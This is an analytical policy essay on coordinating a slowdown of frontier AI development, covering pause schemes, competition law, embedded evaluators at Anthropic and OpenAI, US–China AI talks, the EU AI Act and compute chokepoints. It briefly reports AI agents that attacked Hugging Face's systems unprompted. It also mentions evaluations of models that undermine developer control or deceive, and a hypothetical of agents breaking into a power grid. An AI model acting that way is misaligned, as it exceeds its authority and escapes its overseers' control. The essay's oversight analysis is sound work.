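The third step matters most because a developer that pauses alone falls behind, which gives it a reason not to look too hard for danger. If a failed test also stops its rivals, it loses less by being honest. But a developer that is ahead may still prefer easy tests, and one that is behind might welcome a failure that stops everyone else. The tests therefore need to be hard to weaken and hard to fail on purpose, which is a reason to let outsiders run them.

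Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the first, pausing is voluntary and enforced through public pressure. In the second, developers agree with one another to pause under stated conditions. In the third, they all use the same auditor and agree to pause if any model fails its tests. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

### Competition law

Alaga and Schuett single out competition law as an obstacle, and it affects the four versions differently. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay products can look like an agreement to restrict output. Good motives may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1969 the Justice Department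 sued American carmakers, accusing them of conspiring to hold back pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. Their case closely resembles a joint pause because it concerned an alleged agreement among rivals to slow a technology down.

The second version carries the most legal risk, because competitors promise one another to stop work. A shared auditor reduces how much they learn about each other's plans but doesn't remove the promise. The first version carries the least risk, provided each company actually decides alone. Agreements on how to test a model are also easier to defend than agreements on when to release one. The fourth version largely avoids the problem, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring.

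Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, and Congress could pass an exemption. Both remedies require government action, so competition law weakens the claim that developers can settle the matter among themselves.

### Followers, outsiders and cheats

Suppose the leading developers pause for six weeks while a follower six months behind them continues at its usual speed. The gap shrinks to about four and a half months, and after four such pauses it is almost gone. Critics of pausing usually have Chinese developers in mind as the followers.

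However, how fast followers move partly depends on the leaders. Some followers train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, a practice called distillation, and others might steal a leader's model. A leader that stops releasing models and tightens its security gives them less to copy. The Indian Express reports that Amodei supports measures against both practices, as well as limits on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

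Catching up is also easier than overtaking. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially if the question is whether China would push the frontier much further itself. If he is right, the leaders could pause for several months without losing their lead. But if a follower reached a dangerous capability in that time and released it as an open-weight model, nobody could recall the copies.

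Members of an agreement might also cheat, and the temptation is greater the longer the others would take to notice. Suppose that an agreement lasts 12 months and that mutual restraint is worth 10 units a month more to each developer than racing. A developer that complies gets 120 units. One that secretly keeps racing gets 25 a month until the others discover it, after which everyone races and it gets nothing more. If the others take four months to find out, the cheat gets 100 units, which is less than it would have got by complying, but if they take five months it gets 125. In this example, inspectors have to catch a breach within about four months to remove the incentive to cheat.

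The threat of a renewed race would not deter a developer that expected to reach AGI before being caught. Inspections therefore have to become more frequent, and eventually almost continuous, as developers come to think they are closer to AGI.

### Amodei's plan and the pledges that followed

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, put inspection first. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And in July, OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. Pacing, as he defined it, does not mean halting training. It means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in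 order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. The evaluators check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.
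3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, where they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. On the same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Six days later, more than 100 researchers and others signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They welcomed the calls for embedded evaluators made by Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

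A planner should not record all five as having made the same promise. Amodei and Altman committed their own companies to employee-like access. According to Outlook India, Musk endorsed the call to pace the frontier but added that research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding releases would do little about Amodei's first worry, recursive self-improvement, because that happens inside the company.

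### What the companies have carried out

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that the outside evaluator METR had started to receive employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, only METR is in the highest of three planned tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish.

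OpenAI took until 16 November to name four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe fixed projects. Apollo Research is examining whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and Transluce is checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so its work is closer to consultancy than inspection.

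| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | Six METR staff, with company hardware and office space | Six from Apollo Research for four months, a Transluce team for six weeks, and staff from METR and Goodfire |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Whatever OpenAI agrees each assessment needs |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | For Apollo Research, substantive talks only with approved employees unless OpenAI is brought in |
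| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

OpenAI's programme falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety staff OpenAI had fired, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company was now retreating from. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

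Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research also can't publish a finding based on a conversation with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may report the refusal, which is a real safeguard, though a reader would learn only that something was missing. Mowshowitz is glad that the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees that it doesn't meet the September pledge. He also points out that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the voluntary White House accord signed later that month, without mentioning what Altman had promised.

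Anthropic's choice of evaluators has drawn criticism too. It named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic also pays for Accenture's work. The signatories of the open letter had asked that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they examine, and Accenture does not meet that condition.

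METR's report on Anthropic's research speed omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He noted that the review had begun before the September pledge and was separate from it. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drove the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap".

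His argument is reasonable but incomplete. Information that would prove a developer is keeping its word may also help a rival overtake it. An evaluator that sees everything but publishes only its conclusions would avoid this problem, if the other developers trust it. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so two of the leading developers share an auditor. This brings the industry partway to Alaga and Schuett's third version, but neither company has agreed to pause because of what METR finds at the other.

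### Leading by example

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, argued that a leading company can pull others up by example, which he called a race to the top. He wrote that when new recruits say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, its rivals soon take an interest in that practice. Altman's same-day pledge is good evidence of this. But OpenAI then took two months to follow through and offered more limited access, which suggests that rivals copy a promise more readily than the practice behind it.

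Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company alone decides which work counts as safety, and that outsiders can't tell whether the delays happened. Embedded evaluators could check both, if Anthropic lets them see its research plans and records of computer use.

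Anthropic's CEO no longer relies only on setting an example. He also wants a law with five elements, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out. Developers would have to assess risks when they start training a model or using it internally, as well as when they release it. They would undergo outside testing and audits, accept embedded evaluators, and wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. The authorities could block the training or release of a model whose safeguards didn't match its abilities.

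Karpf had questioned in September whether the industry should police itself at all. Amodei largely agrees, writing in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". According to figures in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants the law to impose. He says the voluntary wait may lengthen. One likely reason for starting so low is that each extra day lets rivals who haven't agreed to wait gain ground on Anthropic.

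## The view that governments matter most

The law Amodei wants would bind even a developer that refuses to agree to it, which no company can do to another. A legislature can impose a waiting period on every developer and fine any that break it.

A government can also send inspectors into a data centre against the owner's wishes, whereas an embedded evaluator needs an invitation. It can use export controls to limit what foreign developers can buy. Only states can conclude treaties, and any pause long enough to involve Chinese developers would probably need one.

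Rivalry between the United States and China limits what each country's companies can agree to. An American developer asked to pause for a year will want to know what DeepSeek and Alibaba will do in the meantime, and other American companies can't tell it. Governments can add to the competitive pressure. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 20 November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This gives developers little reason to expect Washington to welcome a slowdown.

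The view is more convincing about whether governments could bind AI developers than about whether they will, since a state that can slow AI development can also speed it up. At a summit in China in November, President Donald Trump said the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

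### The offices behind each flag

Duettmann and colleagues warned against treating China as one entity because planners can't design a realistic incentive without knowing whom it needs to influence. The same applies to the United States and the European Union, so the table divides all three into the offices that can affect AGI development.

| Kind of office | United States | China | European Union |
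| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top leadership | President, advised by the National Security Council | Xi Jinping and the Politburo Standing Committee; State Council under the premier | Commission president; national leaders in the European Council |
| Commerce and export control | Commerce Department licenses chip exports; Treasury leads on relations with China | Ministry of Commerce controls exports; Vice Premier He Lifeng leads trade talks | A common list of controlled goods; national governments issue the licences |
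| Defence and intelligence | Pentagon and intelligence agencies | Central Military Commission; Ministry of State Security | Mainly national governments |
| Regulators | Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department, under general consumer and competition law; individual states | Cyberspace Administration, which registers public generative AI services | The Commission's AI Office |
| Legislature | Congress | National People's Congress, which follows the Communist Party's lead | European Parliament and Council of the EU |
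| Safety or security institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of Commerce | China AI Safety and Development Association, a grouping of existing bodies | AI Office, alongside national institutes such as France's |

The office with legal authority over a policy may not be the one that decides it. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from getting remote access to advanced American chips in data centres abroad. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had recently faulted Commerce for leaving Megaspeed International, a company tied to a businesswoman under investigation for possible chip smuggling, off a trade blacklist, though he later played down the quarrel. A planner who considered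 only legal authority would have lobbied Commerce while other offices were drafting the rule.

The Pentagon has its own contacts with China. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes a two-day meeting on crisis communications in Washington in early November and another in Shanghai two weeks later on avoiding unsafe encounters between the two militaries. Neither meeting was part of the AI talks, but if an AI system caused an alarming incident at sea, these officers might well talk to each other before anyone at the Treasury spoke to China.

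Presidents also have informal influence that a list of their legal powers would leave out. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the leading AI chip designer, Nvidia, resigned on 12 November after reports of a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, and the board reappointed him on 23 November. Trump confirmed that he and his officials had worked behind the scenes for Huang's return, according to TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026), a Slovak report based on AFP.

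Representative Yassamin Ansari has called on her colleagues in Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency", the opposite of the president's position. One member is far from a majority, but a map that lists the United States only as opposing a pause would leave out a possible ally.

Similar divisions probably exist in China. An official who controls what chatbots tell the public will want different things from AI talks than one responsible for raising industrial output. Chinese officials seldom air such disagreements in public, so a map based on public sources will make China look more united than it is. The European Union's divisions are easy to see, and *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) calls its AI policies fragmented both in Brussels and in the member states.

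### Two-level games

Robert Putnam, an American political scientist, explained in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) why these offices matter to a negotiation. A negotiator plays two games at once, one with the other country and one with the people at home who can block the deal, such as legislators, ministries and powerful industries. Putnam called the agreements that would win approval at home the negotiator's win-set. A deal is possible only if it falls inside both sides' win-sets.

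Suppose the US and China are negotiating how many times a year each may inspect the other's largest AI data centres. The US Senate will reject any treaty with fewer than six visits, and China's security ministry will block any with more than nine. Both countries could accept any number from six to nine. If senators raise their minimum to ten, no deal is possible, however well the two negotiators get on.

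If the senators raise the minimum only to eight, a deal is still possible for eight or nine visits, and the American negotiator has gained by pointing to a difficult Senate. Putnam saw that a small win-set can be a bargaining advantage as well as a danger, so negotiators have a reason to exaggerate how little they can get approved. A good map helps the other side judge whether such claims are true.

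Something close to this happened in the nuclear test-ban talks of the early 1960s. By 1963 American negotiators wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and doubted that the Senate would accept fewer. The Soviet Union offered at most three. The two sides gave up on a complete ban and, with Britain, signed one that left out underground tests and so needed no inspections.

Putnam also distinguished two ways of breaking an agreement. A government may cheat on purpose, or it may sincerely promise something that it can't get approved or carried out at home. The second is a danger for AI agreements. An American treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. A president can avoid that vote by signing an executive agreement instead, but the next president can usually drop it. A planner should therefore check whether each office on the map can block a deal, and whether it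 will still be able to after the next election.

A current example is the memorandum on accident prevention that the American and Chinese militaries are trying to finish. The Korea Times reports that progress has been slow because officials in the US administration disagree with each other. More pressure on Beijing wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

Negotiators can sometimes enlarge a win-set (the range of deals that would be approved at home) by adding something a reluctant group wants. In the Straits Times article *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said a farm deal with China could help Trump in agricultural states after Republican losses in the midterm elections. An agreement on AI might be easier to approve in Washington if it came with soybean sales.

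### The US–China AI dialogue

The US and China already negotiate over AI and farm sales through the same channel. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two countries held an AI dialogue in September as part of their trade consultations. Bessent and He Lifeng led it. It was the first held under that arrangement, but diplomats and national security officials from the two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. Moving the subject to trade officials makes it easier to exchange a concession on AI for one on tariffs, but it also exposes the AI talks to trade disputes. The current trade truce runs only to 10 January 2027, and Beijing threatened countermeasures the day after the November chip rule came out.

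At their Washington summit later in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue, with the next exchange in November. The White House wrote "super intelligence" where China wrote "artificial intelligence", and said both leaders had agreed to its term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Duettmann and colleagues had warned against assuming a shared vocabulary. The difference could matter here because one government might later read a promise about super intelligence as covering only systems far beyond human ability, while the other applied it to every chatbot.

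The two sides described overlapping plans for their November talks. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, set out three topics in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Negotiators would define what counts as a major risk, settle which incidents each side must report and how quickly, and bring more countries into the discussion. Bessent expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

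It is uncertain whether the November exchange took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave the date as the 27th, and Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on the 24th, still described the meeting as planned. A planner should record it as scheduled until one of the governments confirms that it happened.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. By then the two sides had agreed in principle to explore a way of notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but it was unclear what this would cover or how it would work. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in any military decision involving AI, and that no major operation should start without them. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither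 government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. In 2024, by contrast, the White House put in writing that President Biden and Xi wanted humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers much more, but so far it is known only from Bessent's account.

An incident channel would be more modest and probably more useful. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid during a test that went wrong, Chinese officials would see an attack from American computers and have to guess whether Washington had ordered it. A quick, credible explanation could prevent retaliation, but only if Washington knew what had happened. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two could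 then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

Part of the American half of this already exists at state level. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency, normally within 15 days, though that would be far too slow for a hotline. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that the federal government might move slowly on cooperation with China and that California could go first. The US Constitution bars states from making treaties, so California would instead create rules and habits that the federal government could later adopt.

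Experts mostly agree that the talks are unlikely to go much further at present. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, formerly of the National Security Council, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him room to approve talks, while McGuire says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

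### The White House accord and the EU's AI Act

At home, the US government has relied on voluntary promises from AI companies. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

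The accord does include SpaceXAI, which was not among the Frontier Model Forum's first six members. It may also be slightly more enforceable than its text suggests, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and breaking a public promise can count as deception. But nobody can use the accord to make a company delay a model, and it does not protect companies from competition law if they agree to delay one together.

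The European Commission has much stronger powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a level that today's frontier models exceed. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. It must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

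If the Commission suspects a problem, it can demand documents from the developer. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can require access to the model, including its source code. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. A developer that expected to win the race to AGI might accept that cost, so exclusion from a market of about 450 million people is probably the greater threat.

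These powers have large gaps. They apply to models that a company places on the EU market, so a developer can avoid them by not selling there. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It also largely exempts models that a company keeps for internal research, which is where recursive self-improvement would happen. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The Act gives the EU considerable influence over how frontier developers release products, but little control over the pace of their internal research.

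### Government AI institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to learn what advanced models can do. Britain founded the first in November 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. The American institute followed within months and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In late 2024 the two tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, with the companies' consent.

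An international network of such institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. They have tested models together in several languages, partly to learn whether different teams get the same results from the same test. This matters because two governments can't agree to stop at a danger threshold if they measure the danger differently.

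Most of the institutes can't block a release or demand access to a model, so a map should record them as sources of information with little direct power. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is not a founding member of the network, so the network does not connect the two countries whose rivalry matters most. Triolo suggests that the technical staff for an incident channel could work through existing safety institutes. That would give the American and Chinese bodies a shared task.

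### The case for middle powers

Middle powers are states, such as Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, that have international influence but are not superpowers and have no frontier developer. The first reason to include them is that if the US and China agreed to limit large training runs, a developer might move its work to a third country with cheap power and a friendly government. The US government already has this worry about chips, and its November rule increased scrutiny of exports to several countries besides China. Any strict agreement would need some of these states to join.

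Countries other than the US and China also have ways to influence AGI development. A few are home to suppliers that chipmakers can't replace. Others have large markets, and a developer would find it harder to abandon five markets with the same testing rules than to abandon one. These countries can also bring rivals together. In November 2023, the US and China both signed a declaration on AI risks at a summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. They might not have signed if one of them had been the host.

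Negele and colleagues judge that Europe's main strategic levers give it limited influence. They report that Europe hosts only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure and that its companies trail the frontier by six to 12 months. Europe also depends on the US for its security, so a European government that withheld equipment from American companies could expect retaliation. Middle powers look more useful as hosts, testers and necessary signatories than as a restraint on a superpower that doesn't want to stop.

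### Information and speed

The usual objection to relying on governments is that they know too little and act too slowly. Officials learn about unreleased models mostly from the companies that build them. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before most people had used a chatbot built on a large language model, and the Commission's power to fine the makers of such models did not begin until more than five years later.

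Governments can reply that they don't have to wait for a company to volunteer information. Anthropic could remove METR's most informative evidence from a published report, but a law could require it to show that evidence to a regulator in confidence. Officials still need to know what to ask for, which is the best argument for well-staffed institutes, even those with no power to compel disclosure.

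Defenders of this view reply that governments need not be slow, because a legislature can set rules in advance and let others apply them quickly. Under the AI Act's computing threshold, for example, developers take on duties for each new model that crosses it, without a new vote. Officials can also move fast when their leaders want them to. The Commerce Department tightened access to chips through an interim rule without waiting for Congress.

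Agreement between governments is slower, because each has to satisfy its own offices before it can answer the other. Stephen Wu, an investor who commented on the planned US–China hotline for AFP, asked what would count as an incident and "who sits at each end". Nearly two months after the two presidents agreed to set up the hotline, neither government had given a clear public answer.

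## The view that suppliers of chips, data centres and money matter most

Governments that want to check compliance with an agreement on AI need something they can count without relying on company announcements, and hardware is the best candidate. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies make the chips, own the data centres that house them or can afford them. According to this view, those few companies can see and limit what many developers do.

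*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out the argument for compute governance, which means steering AI development by controlling computing power. The argument rests on four properties. Large training runs are detectable because they need big data centres and a lot of electricity. Hardware is excludable, meaning that suppliers can withhold it, while data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to keep from people. Computing power is easy to measure. Finally, a few companies dominate several steps in chip production.

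The first property is hard to dispute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* calculated that the world's AI chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption, not counting other data-centre equipment. Measurement is harder for outsiders. Epoch AI builds its counts from company filings, analysts' estimates and press reports, and in *AI Chip Sales* it says that most of its 90 per cent confidence intervals span a factor of about two. These estimates are precise enough to compare countries, but to enforce a limit, inspectors would need the suppliers' own sales records.

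### From lithography machines to electricity

The chain starts with ASML's lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. A company such as Nvidia designs accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI, and sends the designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. Accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds them data quickly. A cloud provider then installs thousands of accelerators in a data centre and rents them to developers.

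The foundry shares in the table are from The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), and the memory shares are from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) gives Nvidia's share, and TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) gives the cloud providers' shares. Epoch AI estimates who owns the installed chips.

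| Link | Main firms and latest share | Jurisdiction | Lever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lithography | ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines | Netherlands | Choosing who gets machines, spare parts and servicing |
| Fabrication | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% (Q2 2026) | Taiwan, South Korea, China | Allocating factory time or refusing orders |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% (Q2 2026, rounded) | South Korea, US | Allocating supply through long contracts |
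| Accelerator design | Nvidia over 60% of AI computing power; Google and Amazon most of the rest | US | Choosing customers; building location checks into chips |
| Cloud services | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% (Q3 2026) | US | Checking customers' identities; suspending access |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71% of AI computing power (Q4 2025) | US companies with sites in many countries | Delaying construction; admitting inspectors |
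| Electricity | Local utilities and grid operators, with no meaningful world share | Wherever the site is | Delaying a connection or limiting supply |

These percentages cover different markets. TSMC's share is of contract manufacturing for every kind of chip, including cheap ones unrelated to AI, so its share of advanced AI chips is probably higher. The cloud shares include ordinary business computing, and AI services make up only about a third of that market.

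Market shares can also change quickly. The investment bank Bernstein estimated from Korean export statistics that Samsung overtook SK hynix in high-bandwidth memory in the third quarter, with sales of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion, as Kwon (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. This matters less to a planner than it seems, because both companies answer to the South Korean government, and together they had about five-sixths of the market in the second quarter, whichever one led.

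Scarcity gives suppliers more power over their customers. ASML expects its planned output for 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand, and some customers already want to place orders for 2030, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). A company in that position can turn one customer away and sell the machine to another. Long contracts limit this freedom. SK hynix has already promised 14 large customers at least half of what it can make in 2027 and 2028, according to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in the third quarter of 2026* (2026).

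Suppliers might not use these levers to slow AI development. TSMC earned 68 per cent of its third-quarter revenue from high-performance computing, a category that includes AI, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. A slower race would probably mean fewer orders. Suppliers that jointly refused to serve a developer could also face trouble under competition law. Governments often decide when a supplier withholds its goods, as the Dutch government does when ASML needs an export licence. The map should therefore record both the company that can withhold the goods and the government that can order it to.

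Electricity is different because the supplier is usually local. A developer may have several cloud providers to choose from, but only one grid at a given site. The developer can sometimes generate its own power, as xAI did when it brought gas turbines to its first data centre in Memphis while waiting for a larger grid connection.

### Investors and lenders

Developers also depend on other people's money. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026 and said this spending was consuming most of the largest cloud companies' operating profits. OpenAI alone planned to spend $50 billion on computing that year. A developer spending at that rate has to raise money often, and investors can set new conditions each time.

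Investors may ask for board seats, a veto over major changes or the right to pay in stages. When SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed in 2025 to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, it kept the right to halve the amount if OpenAI didn't finish converting to a more conventional company by the end of the year. An investor could tie a payment to outside safety testing in the same way.

A large stake doesn't always bring voting rights or board seats. Court documents reported in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14 per cent of Anthropic but had neither. A planner should record what each investor can require or block, as well as how much it owns.

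Lenders have narrower aims, because they are repaid with interest but don't share in the profits if a developer succeeds. They commonly take a claim on the borrower's assets, limit its further borrowing and require it to keep a minimum amount of cash. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, has borrowed against its chips and its customers' contracts. If it missed its payments, its lenders could gain a say over who used the chips.

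Debt and long rental contracts can make a pause harder. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $15 billion a year for computing power, according to Epoch AI, so six weeks would cost up to about $1.7 billion. Anthropic could use many of the chips to serve customers during a training pause, so it wouldn't waste all that money. But a smaller developer with fewer customers might be unable to pay for idle machines. Planners could ask lenders and cloud providers to defer payments during an agreed pause, which might persuade such a developer to join.

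### Drawing the graph and finding a chokepoint

A dependency graph has a dot for each organisation and an arrow from each supplier to each of its customers. To find a chokepoint, a planner removes one supplier at a time and asks how many developers would lose their supply and how long they would take to replace it.

Suppose a chip maker, M, supplies two clouds, X and Y. Developer A rents all its computing power from X, B rents half from each cloud, and C rents all of its from Y. Multiplying the supply lost, measured in developers' worth, by the number of months needed to replace it gives a rough score in developer-months.

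| Supplier removed | Supply lost | Developers' worth | Time to replace | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud X | All of A's, half of B's | 1.5 | 6 months | 9 |
| Cloud Y | Half of B's, all of C's | 1.5 | 12 months | 18 |
| Chip maker M | All new chips for A, B and C | 3 | 36 months | 108 |

M is clearly the chokepoint, but cutting off its supply takes longer to have an effect. A cloud can suspend a customer's access within hours. If M stops deliveries, the chips already in the data centres keep working, and developers only lose the computing power they would have added. That can still be a large loss. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so without new chips that year it would have ended with about a quarter of the computing power it actually had. The clouds are therefore more useful for enforcing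 a six-week pause, and the chip maker for enforcing an agreement that lasts several years.

Suppose Y designs its own chips and stops buying from M. Removing M no longer affects C, and it affects only half of B's supply. But if M and Y use the same foundry, removing the foundry stops new chips for all three developers. The planner has to follow the arrows back until they no longer lead to shared suppliers. The planner also has to know whether suppliers are alternatives or are needed together. A cloud can use either M's chips or Y's, but each chip needs both a foundry and memory, so a shortage of foundry capacity or memory is enough to stop production. An alternative supplier helps only if it has spare capacity.

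Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic depends entirely on one cloud provider. OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and has since signed deals with Google and Amazon. Anthropic relied on Google and Amazon before adding CoreWeave and SpaceXAI. Losing one provider would hurt either company but probably not stop its work, though replacing a large provider could take many months while chips are scarce.

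TSMC is much harder to replace. Samsung makes advanced chips too, but moving a design between foundries means redoing much of the work, and a new factory takes years to build. ASML's EUV machines have no substitute. But halting ASML's sales would take longer to affect chip supply than action against any other supplier in the chain, since existing factories would keep producing chips at least until they needed parts and servicing.

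### Companies with several roles

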